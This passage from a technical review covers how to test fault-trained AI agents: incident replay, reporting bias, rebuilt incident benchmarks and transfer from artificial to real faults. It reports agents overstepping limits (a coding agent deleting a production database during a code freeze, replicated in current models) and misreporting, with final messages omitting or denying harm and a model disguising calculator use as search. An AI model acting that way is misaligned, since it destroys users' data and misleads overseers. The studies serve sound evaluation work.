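In one incident, a malformed character cut a request short, and the server replied with error 400. A logging mistake then saved the error text in a file meant to hold research notes for the next job. A language model read the file and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models), which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. An injector can easily return error 400 in reply to an agent's call, but here the error reached the model later, as data in a file meant for research notes.

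Another job failed for two days with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because the backup provider's free quota had run out. Three layers of software had each removed part of that explanation, so the message looked like an ordinary server error, one of the most common faults in Rabanser and colleagues' mix. But retrying would probably not have helped until the quota was renewed.

Wu's incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, whereas Kraishan's injected faults occur once, at a set step. A person reading the agent's output noticed about 70% of Wu's incidents, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. In the longest incident, the operating system was blocking both a backup and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

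These incidents can't show how common silent failures are, because Wu treated loud failures as routine operations and reported only silent ones. Wu's all-silent record is therefore compatible with a mix of injected faults that is 90% loud. The record also leaves out failures that were still silent when the study ended, so the true durations may be longer. All the incidents come from one system, and Wu classified them with the help of an AI model but no independent annotator. The record does establish that the mix omits some kinds of serious production failure.

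### Reporting bias

A record of failures depends on what happened and on what people noticed and wrote down. Li and colleagues sorted 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub using the same scheme, and the two collections differ sharply.

| Failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
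| Agent misread its input | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The first four rows each cover one type, while the last covers a whole stage of the agent's work. A developer would conclude from GitHub that tools fail far more often than plans, but would conclude the opposite from the papers.

Li and colleagues describe these numbers as differences in visibility and don't claim that they reflect how often each failure occurs. A crashed tool call gives a developer an error message to paste into a bug report, but a poor plan may not. Their GitHub search terms also included "error", "timeout" and "crash", which makes obvious failures easier to find. The 47-point difference in the last row stayed between 43 and 47 points when they left out the ten largest projects or gave every project equal weight, so a few unusual projects don't explain it. However, these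 checks can't distinguish rare failures from rarely reported ones.

The last row also implies a total variation distance of at least 0.47 between the two collections when sorted by stage. An injector that matched the GitHub failures perfectly would therefore be at least 0.47 away from the failures in the papers, so a close match to a single source is weak evidence of a match to production.

A fault type's share of a log is proportional to its true share of failures multiplied by the chance that someone records it. Suppose 40% of a service's failures are loud and 60% are silent, and the operator records 54% of the loud ones but only 4% of the silent ones. Out of 1,000 failures, the log would contain 216 loud ones and 24 silent ones. This recording bias would make loud failures 90% of the log, although they are only 40% of all failures.

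An operator who knows the recording rates can reverse the calculation by dividing each count by its rate. The recording rate for silent failures is hard to estimate because people have to check a random sample of runs that seemed fine. For the booking agent, they would check them against the airline's own records. When the rate is as low as 4%, a small error in it changes the result a lot. If the rate were 3%, the same 24 recorded cases would represent 800 silent failures instead of 600.

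Researchers can also derive possible failures from documentation, including failures nobody has noticed. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) does this for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and for the platforms that run such agents. It derives 14 guarantees that a deployment must provide when the platform stops, restarts or replaces the agent's program. One is that saved conversations survive a restart. Of the 265 open-source systems that needed this guarantee, 37.4% lacked it, a problem that injecting faults into tool calls would not reveal.

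Mastouri and colleagues then caused such events in 12 systems. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred, and all seven guarantees they expected to hold did. They also searched project histories and found 122 repairs by developers, which covered 12 of the 14 guarantees. The other two may concern rare problems, or ones that developers haven't noticed. This check runs in the opposite direction from the one above, since it measures the share of derived types that have a counterpart in practice, not the share of real failures that the 14 types account for.

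Sets of injected faults also have selection effects. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentErrata, a collection made by injecting agent mistakes, such as repeating steps or stopping too early, into successful runs. It includes only cases where the mistake made the whole task fail. In Who&When, an existing set of 184 failed runs that the paper also uses, the annotation usually marks the first possible mistake, even if the agent could have corrected it later. AgentNoiseBench applies the opposite filter to AgentErrata's and includes only faults that leave the task solvable. The proportion of recoverable faults in such sets is therefore a design choice, and comparing it with the proportion in production would be meaningless.

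### Correcting for a different mix

Once a team has a credible estimate of the production mix, it can reweight its test results without running new tests. To do this, it averages the recovery rates, using the production shares as weights.

Suppose the booking agent recovers from 80% of loud faults and 30% of silent ones. On the injected mix from the first table, which is 90% loud and 10% silent, its overall recovery rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. On the production mix of 40% loud and 60% silent, the same agent's rate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%. An operator who relied on the biased log in the previous example would expect the 75% rate in production and so overestimate recovery by 25 percentage points.

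The change of 25 points equals the total variation distance (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the two recovery rates (50 points). With more than two types, the average can change by at most the distance multiplied by the difference between the best and worst rates. At a distance of 0.1, a wrong mix can therefore change the average by at most a tenth of that difference. At 1.0, the production average could be anywhere between the best and worst rates, whatever the average on injected faults.

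Reweighting makes the result less precise when it gives a lot of weight to fault types that were rarely tested. If the team ran 200 tests in the injected mix, only 20 had silent faults. The standard error of the average is about 3 points under the injected mix and about 6 points under the production mix. A team that expects to reweight should therefore test more silent faults than the injected mix would include.

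Changing the shares also doesn't correct for injected timeouts that clear sooner than real ones. Splitting timeouts into short and long types would fix this, but only if the tests contain both.

Reweighting cannot help with fault types that nobody injected. In the booking example, a third of the silent production failures are conversations lost in a restart. The developers never injected these, so the 30% recovery rate for silent faults comes entirely from outdated prices. The 50% figure therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the agent handles lost conversations equally well.

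Without that assumption, loud faults contribute 32 points to the average (40% of failures, 80% recovery) and outdated prices contribute 12 (40% of failures, 30% recovery). Lost conversations, the remaining 20% of failures, could contribute 0 to 20 points, so the true average is between 44% and 64%. Changing the weights can't narrow this range because there is no recovery rate for lost conversations.

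The range is even wider for the gain from fault training. On an untested type, the trained agent could do better than its control in every case or worse in every case. If that type makes up 20% of failures, it could raise or lower the overall gain by up to 20 points, more than twice the 8.9 points that Zhou and colleagues measured on withheld execution errors. A team that knows which type is missing can narrow the range by testing some cases of it, either by injecting the fault or by replaying recorded incidents.

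## Can recorded incidents be replayed as a fair test?

Testers can replay a recorded incident faithfully until the new agent does something the old one did not. After that, someone has to decide what the tools would have returned, and the result may depend on that decision. The choice of incidents also affects fairness, because a collection of one agent's failures favors almost any other agent.

### Replaying the outdated price

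In the booking incident, the agent paid €210 for a seat it thought cost €140. A replay takes five steps:

1. Select the incident.
2. Restore the state before it, including the user's request, the available seats and the fares at that time.
3. Serve the recorded tool responses whenever the new agent makes a recorded call.
4. Let the new agent make its own decisions.
5. Score the final state by checking which booking exists and what the user paid.

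*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that does the third step. The software saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. It also numbers repeated calls in order, so the third search in the replay gets the response to the third search in the log.

Suppose the new agent has learned to check prices before it pays.

| Old agent's call | Recorded response | New agent's call | Response in the replay |
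|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Timeout | Search | Timeout |
| Search | Rate limit | Search | Rate limit |
| Search | Fare of €140 | Search | Fare of €140 |
| Hold the seat | Seat held | Search again | None in the log |
| Confirm the booking | €210 charged | | |

When the new agent searches a fourth time, as its training was meant to teach it to do, the log has no result to return. That search might have returned €210, or €140 again if the airline's stored prices were still out of date. The later charge shows what the seat cost, but not what the search would have returned. The log also lacks current prices for the other flights, so the tester can't tell whether the agent should have booked a different seat under €150 or told the user that there was none.

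A replay can return the wrong response even when the new agent's call matches a recorded one. The old agent may have hit the rate limit because it retried immediately after the timeout. If the new agent waits a minute before retrying, the real service might return fares, but the replay still returns the rate-limit error.

Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes a replayed call more or fewer times than the log contains, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if the counts stay the same. Testers shouldn't count such a stop as a failure or discard the run, since discarding it would remove a case where the new agent behaved differently. If 60 of 100 replays finish without this error and 30 of those succeed, the success rate is between 30% and 70%, depending on how the other 40 would have ended. Reporting how often the fault-trained model and its control each trigger the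 error also helps.

Replaying everything, including the model's own responses, avoids the problem, but no model runs, so it doesn't test a new agent. It can't test a repaired tool either. On Chawla and Koul's six incidents, full replay gave the same failing result whether the tool was faulty or fixed.

### What to do when the log runs out

The simplest remedy is to end the test once the model has made its decision. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, deleted the rest and had another model write the next response. They used these responses to estimate how often that model would misbehave after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

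For the booking agent, the replay would stop just after the €140 result, and the tester would check whether the agent's next action verifies the price. This would show whether the agent notices the problem, but not whether it completes the task.

In a replay, the earlier part of the conversation still comes from the old agent, and the new agent might never have reached that point. In OpenAI's tests, this mismatch mattered less than differences between the test and production environments. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

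A related method replays the whole incident but gives the new model only recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for investigations of technical incidents and compares the old and new models' conclusions at each step. The method works best when the model only has to interpret evidence, and it can't show whether the model would have asked for the right evidence.

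A replay can also switch to live tools when the recorded responses run out. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs an agent with working tools and saves every response. It then repeats the task with one response changed, for example to an outdated value. Calls that match the first run get the saved responses, but once the agent departs from that run, its calls go to the live tools. A developer can add a remedy, such as automatic retries, and test the agent against the same fault again.

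Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best configuration passed 105 and the weakest 77. On the 40 scenarios with silent data faults, the best passed 29 and the weakest 13. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on outdated data fell from 4 to 3. The evaluation gave all agents the same fixed responses, so it doesn't show how well the switch to live tools works.

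In one scenario, the agent is asked for India's current population, but the tool returns the 2011 census figure. Three of the five configurations presented it as current, although the response included the year. A live search is a reasonable way to continue this test because the correct answer changes slowly. A month after the booking incident, however, a live search can't return fares for a flight that has already left. Live tools can also do damage, since confirming a booking would buy a real ticket. Mazumder and Lia therefore recommend live comparisons only for servers that are read-only or isolated.

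A third remedy is a simulator, usually a language model that writes the missing responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used inside OpenAI. They showed another model two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator had the original log, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The original log helped less when the new model took a very different path.

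A realistic response can still be wrong. Fares of €140 and €210 would both look plausible to a judge, but the booking agent could pass with one and fail with the other.

Simulated errors need particular care in tests of fault training. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that simulators based only on documentation returned generic errors instead of the real server's codes and formats. The paper checked its own simulator against 50 real interactions, half of which had failed, after restoring the state that preceded each one.

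*Firefly* (2026) generates training data from recorded tool calls, using both saved and simulated responses. In its runs, 78.9% of responses were exact copies of real ones. If a call differs slightly from a recorded one, a model writes a response based on the record, but if it differs in meaning, the agent gets an error. In an incident replay, that error would be a fault that never happened in the real incident, and only agents whose calls differed in meaning from the recorded ones would get it.

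The fourth remedy is to rebuild the environment, so that tools compute their responses from a restored state.

| Remedy | What the fourth search returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the decision | Nothing, because the test has ended | The outcome of the task remains unknown |
| Saved responses, then live tools | Today's fares | The world has changed since the incident |
| Simulator | An invented list of fares | A plausible response may be wrong |
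| Rebuilt environment | Fares from a copy of the booking system | Testers have to fill gaps in the records |

A randomized trial in live use avoids these reconstructions, but it exposes real users to the failures.

### Rebuilding an incident from a report

The largest attempt to rebuild agent incidents is ROGUE-AI, which Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. From 253 reports of agents causing harm, they built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Most involve an agent that overlooked a hazard or followed an attacker's instructions. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, only 2 caused harm mainly through an attempt to recover from an error. The collection is therefore a poor sample of tool failures, but the replication method applies to them.

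Wang and colleagues set six criteria for a replication:

1. Somebody checks the report against a primary source. They had to correct 76 of the 253 records, and sources contradicted another two.
2. A current model makes the decision again, because rerunning the old commands tests only the commands.
3. A matched control removes only the hazard, since the task might cause harm without it.
4. Code judges the harm from the final state. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.
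5. An automated pipeline builds the test from the report, so that the collection can keep up with new incidents.
6. The test runs offline and on any model.

The first four affect whether an individual test is fair. The last two mainly make the tests cheaper and easier to repeat, although running offline also prevents real damage.

The main example is from July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period in which the agent was not supposed to change anything. The report attributes the deletion to development work and the live site sharing a database.

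In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to repair a search function. The project's documentation mentions that tests and the live site share a database. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair, they recreate a table and wipe 1,206 production records. The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation. Results varied by model, though, and GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 66 incident sessions.

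Such a test shows that the hazard can cause the harm, but not whether a given model would have avoided the original deletion, because the builders had to replace missing details with neutral defaults.

These details may matter a lot for individual incidents. In one check, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at similar overall rates in both sets, 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But the two versions of an incident gave the same result, repeated or not, for only 6 of the 11. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since most versions had only three incident sessions. An average over many rebuilt incidents seems more reliable than any single result.

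ROGUE-AI reports a success rate of 89%, but the five main models repeated the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Another 39 succeeded later, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 in later rounds, mostly after changes such as extra turns or missing product details. The controls received the same changes. The remaining 12 never reproduced the harm, and in seven of those the incident report described the destructive command but little of what led to it. An operator with complete logs would have to guess much less when reconstructing an incident.

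To use this design for fault training, testers could rebuild the booking system in two versions, one with the outdated price and one with the current price. They would then run the fault-trained model and its clean-trained control several times in each version. A few runs without harm are weak evidence of safety, since even 15 are compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

### Incidents in repaired software

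When a bug in the operator's own software caused the incident, developers may still have the broken version and the repair. They can test for the symptom before and after applying the repair, and keep the incident only if the repair makes the symptom disappear. The agent can then work with the broken version, while the repaired one serves as the matched control.

Benchmarks for automatic bug fixing keep a case only if its tests fail before the repair and pass after it, but this rule can let in unfair cases. *SWE-Factory* (2025) found tests that failed before the repair only because they couldn't start. One test called a function that the repair introduced, so a model could pass only by guessing the function's name. The paper recommends excluding such cases.

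The rule also excludes many real incidents. It can't cover a provider's outage that ended by itself, because there is no repair to test. Incidents that depend on outside services may no longer run. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of repaired software, excluded nine cases that it couldn't run, for reasons such as a retired service or an unreachable server. It excluded 12 more because their tests couldn't run in isolation, and 66 because their tests couldn't run repeatedly.

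Intermittent faults are another difficulty. If a symptom appears in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it before the repair and an 80% chance of making a useless repair look successful. With 20 runs before and 20 after, each of these mistakes has a probability of about 1%. Researchers can keep such cases with enough work. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi and Sumon, 2026) collects 1,115 tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, with scripts to reproduce the failure and apply the repair.

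Timeouts, rate limits and outdated prices often come from outside services or appear only occasionally, so a collection of repaired bugs will probably contain too few of the faults that agents practice on.

### Incidents chosen because an agent failed

Operators usually save an incident because their agent failed, so a replacement will look better on saved incidents even if it is identical. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. In 500 tasks of each kind, it fails 50 easy tasks and 250 hard ones. The old agent's score on these 300 incidents is 0% because only its failures were saved. An exact copy would complete 45 of the easy tasks and 125 of the hard ones, or 57% overall.

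Running the old agent again removes the part of this advantage that comes from chance. But the collection still concentrates on the old agent's particular weaknesses, and this can affect related models too.

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this effect in language tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 models in turn as a filter to remove easy questions from four datasets. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all models, but especially for those built on the same base model as the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter.

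*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) formally analyzes benchmarks that keep only questions that few models in a panel can answer. If an outside model takes a panel member's place, the replaced model's score on the kept questions can't fall, provided the answers being scored are the same ones used to select the questions. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the penalty for being on the panel persisted when the models answered in another prompt format. Models outside the panel were also at a slight disadvantage when half the panel came from their own model line.

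If the deployed agent is the clean-trained control, a test built from its failures will tend to favor the fault-trained model. Failures of an agent unrelated to either model are safer to use. DataTrace's mined incidents avoid this bias because people, rather than agents, made the original mistakes.

Past failures can also be a poor guide to future behavior. Williams and colleagues compared predictions based on ordinary conversations with predictions based on prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, those prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time.

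One answer is to add matched runs in which the old agent succeeded. For each incident, the tester randomly selects such runs from the same week, with the same kind of task and the same tools. Some should contain the same fault, to show whether the new agent can still handle cases that the old one could. Others should contain no fault, to reveal needless retries and checks. People should also review a sample of these runs for silent failures.

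The tester can then weight the two groups by how common they are. If incidents make up 2% of all runs, an agent that gains 40 points on them but loses one point on the rest is 0.18 points worse overall. A test on incidents alone would show only the 40-point gain.

### Incidents the model may have read about

Postmortems, the reports companies publish after a failure, can end up in training data. A model might then avoid a hazard because it has memorized the report. Tests of bug fixing have the same problem, since the bug and its fix are often public. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models identified the faulty file from a description of the bug without seeing the code.

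Wang and colleagues gave three models the opening of each replication to check whether they recognized the incident. The models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108 replications. Those 12 produced harm about as often as the others (7 of 12, against 48 of 96), so recognition did not visibly reduce harm. But 12 is a small sample, and a model may have learned from an incident without being able to name it.

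A split by date is a stronger safeguard. Testers use only incidents that happened after the starting model's training cutoff and after the developers collected their fault-training examples. The second date matters because developers may have modeled the injected faults on known incidents.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that comparing scores on old and new incidents doesn't isolate the effect of memorization, because the tasks also differ. A better test compares the fault-trained model with its control on the new incidents. If the fault-trained model still leads, memory of earlier reports about those incidents can't explain the lead.

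Choosing incidents that postdate the model's training data doesn't help if the agent can find the postmortem during the test, for example through a web search. Running the replay offline prevents this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts at least five kinds of contamination, including some that occur during a run, and finds that a private test set addresses only one of the five.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split their incidents by date in *MetaRCA*. Their program, also called MetaRCA, ranks likely causes of failures in cloud systems but is not an agent. They built it partly from 563 incident reports by the telecom company China Unicom, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and tested it on 59 separate production incidents from June to August 2025.

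MetaRCA ranked the faulty service first in 66% of the new incidents, compared with 38% for the best of five other methods. Without the old reports, it ranked the correct measurement among its top three in 72% of cases, down from 82%. The old reports seem to have helped with later incidents, although the difference is only about six cases.

Replay is much easier for MetaRCA than for a booking agent because MetaRCA only reads recorded measurements. Its conclusions can't change them, so replay never reaches a situation the log doesn't cover.

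The test incidents also come from the same company as the reports. A split by date ensures that the incidents are new, but some may still repeat familiar types of fault. Anyone testing fault training should therefore label each later incident by fault type and report results separately for types the agent practiced and types it did not.

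## What happened when other models trained on artificial faults met real ones?

Most models trained on artificial faults did far worse on real ones than on artificial ones, although coding agents that practiced on planted bugs did get better at fixing real bugs. These results come from bug detectors, image classifiers and coding agents. Researchers have seldom made the same comparison for agents that recover from tool failures, where DataTrace's mined incidents are the nearest equivalent. The results from other fields give some idea of what to expect when a fault-trained booking agent goes into service.

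### Bug detectors and the base rate

A bug detector reads a piece of code and predicts whether it contains a mistake, such as the wrong variable in a formula. Collections of real bugs are small, so researchers usually took correct programs, used software to insert mistakes at random, and trained detectors on the results. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) explains why these detectors failed in practice.

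Researchers trained CuBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of source code, on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with injected bugs. On new injected bugs, its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) and recall (the share of bugs it flags) were close to perfect. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the injected ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When the researchers also added correct code to imitate how rare bugs are in practice, precision dropped to 3%.

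The first change affected only the bugs, and the second affected only the base rate, the share of functions that contain a bug. So the switch to unfamiliar bugs mainly caused the detector to miss bugs, and the low base rate made nearly all its warnings wrong.

The effect of the base rate is simple arithmetic. If a detector flags a share r of buggy functions and a share f of correct ones, and there are n correct functions for every buggy one, then

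precision = r / (r + f × n).

The main test has 336 real wrong-variable bugs and about 61,500 correct functions. On this test, a detector trained only on injected bugs had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.4%, which implies that it flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions. With equal numbers of correct and buggy functions, its precision would be 87%. At 2,000 correct functions per bug, a ratio that He and colleagues cite from earlier work, its precision would be about 0.3%.

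They also separated the two causes in training. After a first phase with injected bugs, some detectors went through a second phase in which correct code vastly outnumbered the bugs, which were either injected or real. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training | Wrong variables found (of 336) | False alarms | Wrong operators found (of 491) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
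| Injected bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic base rate | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic base rate | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |
| Real bugs only, at a realistic base rate | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |

Training on data where bugs were about as rare as in real code removed almost all the false alarms, but the detector then missed most of the bugs. When the second phase of training used real bugs, the detector found more than twice as many wrong-variable bugs and seven times as many wrong-operator bugs. This took only 626 real wrong-variable bugs and 872 real wrong-operator bugs, compared with roughly 150,000 injected bugs of each kind.

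The injected bugs were still useful, because a detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs never raised a warning. The order of training also mattered. When He and colleagues mixed all the data into one training phase, the few real bugs had little effect, and the wrong-variable detector raised about 1,350 false alarms.

They then ran the final detectors on current open-source projects and checked 100 warnings of each kind by hand. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser quality problems and 40 were false alarms. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality problems, mostly harmless departures from Python conventions. The detector had learned to flag these because the "real bugs" from GitHub included similar corrections. A developer who trains agents on logged production failures could have the same problem if the failures are imprecisely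 labeled.

### Planted bugs and accidental ones

If models trained on artificial bugs do worse on real ones because the two differ, more realistic artificial bugs should help. *DeepMutants* (2021) found some support for this. Training bug detectors on mutations chosen to fit the surrounding code improved their performance on real bugs by 5.82%, though each detector still did best on the kind of mutation it had trained on.

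Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding agents in *BugPilot*. They asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to an existing program. If the change broke one of the program's tests, they kept the broken version as a training task. For comparison, they told the same agent to plant a bug on purpose. Claude then tried to repair both kinds of bug, and they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its successful repairs.

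After training on about 5,600 repairs from two existing collections, the model scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training on another 1,200 repairs raised the score to 51.9% when the bugs were accidental, but left it at 49.9% when they were deliberately planted. Adding the same amount of data from one or the other existing collection instead gave 50.5% and 50.7%.

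The abstract presents this as a 2% advantage with 1,200 examples against 3,000 (the introduction gives 2,300 for the larger set). The comparison between sets of equal size is more informative, and it shows an advantage of 1.2 to 2 points. Imitating the repairs of accidental bugs didn't help a 14-billion-parameter model, whose score went from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the same bugs brought it to 42.2%.

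It's also unclear whether realism produced the gain. The accidental bugs are spread across bug types much as human-made ones are, but they are far larger. The average change that introduced one touched 4.2 files, compared with 1.2 for the real issues, and contained about 11 times as much text. They are also harder to fix, as Claude repaired 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate bugs and 71% of the real issues. The model may have learned more from the accidental bugs because they were difficult.

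Human judgments of realism don't settle this either. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) generates bugs modeled on real historical fixes. People who compared them with issues from SWE-bench Verified judged the generated bug more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% for a second version of the method. A perfect imitation would be picked about 50% of the time. The raters apparently had an idea of a typical bug that real bugs don't always match.

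### Agents that plant their own bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single 32-billion-parameter model both plant and repair bugs. To plant a bug, the model removes code from a real program or undoes past changes, then weakens the tests that would expose the damage. To repair it, the model sees the original versions of those tests and has to make them pass. The reward for planting a bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, so it is highest for bugs that are rarely but sometimes solved. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the reward is −0.8.

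Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 real issues. Those issues are described in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never used. According to the paper, the typical standard error for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points. That is small compared with the 10.4-point gain but as large as BugPilot's gain.

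The self-play model also stayed ahead of a model that trained in the same programs on issues and tests that people wrote or selected. This is the clearest case so far of artificial faults preparing a model for real ones. However, there was no control that practiced other programming tasks, so the gain over the starting model may partly reflect general practice.

How well the training worked depended on how the model planted bugs. When simply told to introduce a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked least well. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with undoing past changes worked best.

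Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later replicated the method in *SWE-growth* and found a much smaller gain. They ran their own version on Qwen3-Coder-30B, starting from 101 issues, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. The gain was probably small partly because the model could learn nothing from most of the generated bugs. The learning method compares several attempts at the same task, so it needs both successes and failures. In a pilot with 63 bugs, all four attempts failed on 47 and all four succeeded on 3, which left 13 useful bugs. Chen and colleagues' agents may have had the same problem when every training attempt contained a fault.

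Adding repairs by a stronger model, and choosing tasks that this model solved more often than the learner, brought the score to 31.7%. These changes also raised the score on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work that was absent from training, from 11.0% to 17.2%. Starting from 1,000 issues of the same kind instead of 101 improved the best SWE-bench Pro score from 32.0% to 33.3%, but the TerminalBench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

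Self-play can also produce bugs that become less like real ones. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* with 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty solutions. One was a correct solution in which people had planted a mistake, two were failed attempts by language models, and one was a language model's failed attempt that people had edited. The tasks and tests were identical, so any difference in repair rates comes from the source of the bug.

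Ordinary self-play improved repair at first, but performance later declined, mostly on the two versions that people had worked on. A failing test proves that a program is broken, but not that anyone would plausibly break it that way. The bug-planting role can therefore earn its reward with bugs that are hard and strange. Rewarding software for injecting tool faults that make the agent struggle would likewise encourage hard, strange faults.

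Choi and colleagues countered the drift with 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the repair training and rewarded the bug-planting role for producing similar bugs. Together, the two changes raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone raised it only slightly, to 29.5% or 30.9%.

Nobody planted the bugs in the language models' failed attempts, so they are this benchmark's closest counterpart to production failures. The table shows how repair rates depended on the reference bugs.

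| Reference bugs in training | Planted by people | Qwen-7B's own errors | gpt-oss-20b's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Planted by people only | 67.5% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Reference bugs planted by people helped little with errors that had not been planted. With 127 tasks, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the gain of about 9 to 13 points appeared only when the reference set included errors from the same models. This suggests that a few hundred logged failures would help a booking agent mainly with failures of the same kinds.

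### Image classifiers

Image recognition researchers had faced the problem of withheld fault types years earlier. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

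Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises scored 11% to 14% on the one left out, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for networks trained on it directly. With guessing as the control's score, the transfer ratio is about 0.1.

This failure was partly due to the training recipe. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that carefully tuned training with two kinds of noise generalized well to corruptions the network had not seen. It matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted pictures. The amount of noise mattered, as did the share of faulty attempts in Chen and colleagues' training. But ImageNet-C is artificial too, so this is evidence about corruption types withheld from training, not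 about real photographs.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made the comparison with real photographs, using 204 models in 213 test conditions. They began by removing the effect of general ability. Among models without special robustness training, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on a new set of photographs very closely. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

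ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach on those photographs. For agents, this measure would improve on subtracting the clean gain from the gain under faults, but it requires results from many ordinary models.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse overall. On one set of video frames, models trained against adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on those frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the plain difference in accuracy on the shifted data.

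Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Robustness to adversarial examples showed almost no correlation (−0.05). Most robustness training did not improve robustness to the real shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, which sometimes helped a little. One augmentation method based on artificial image transformations also helped on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

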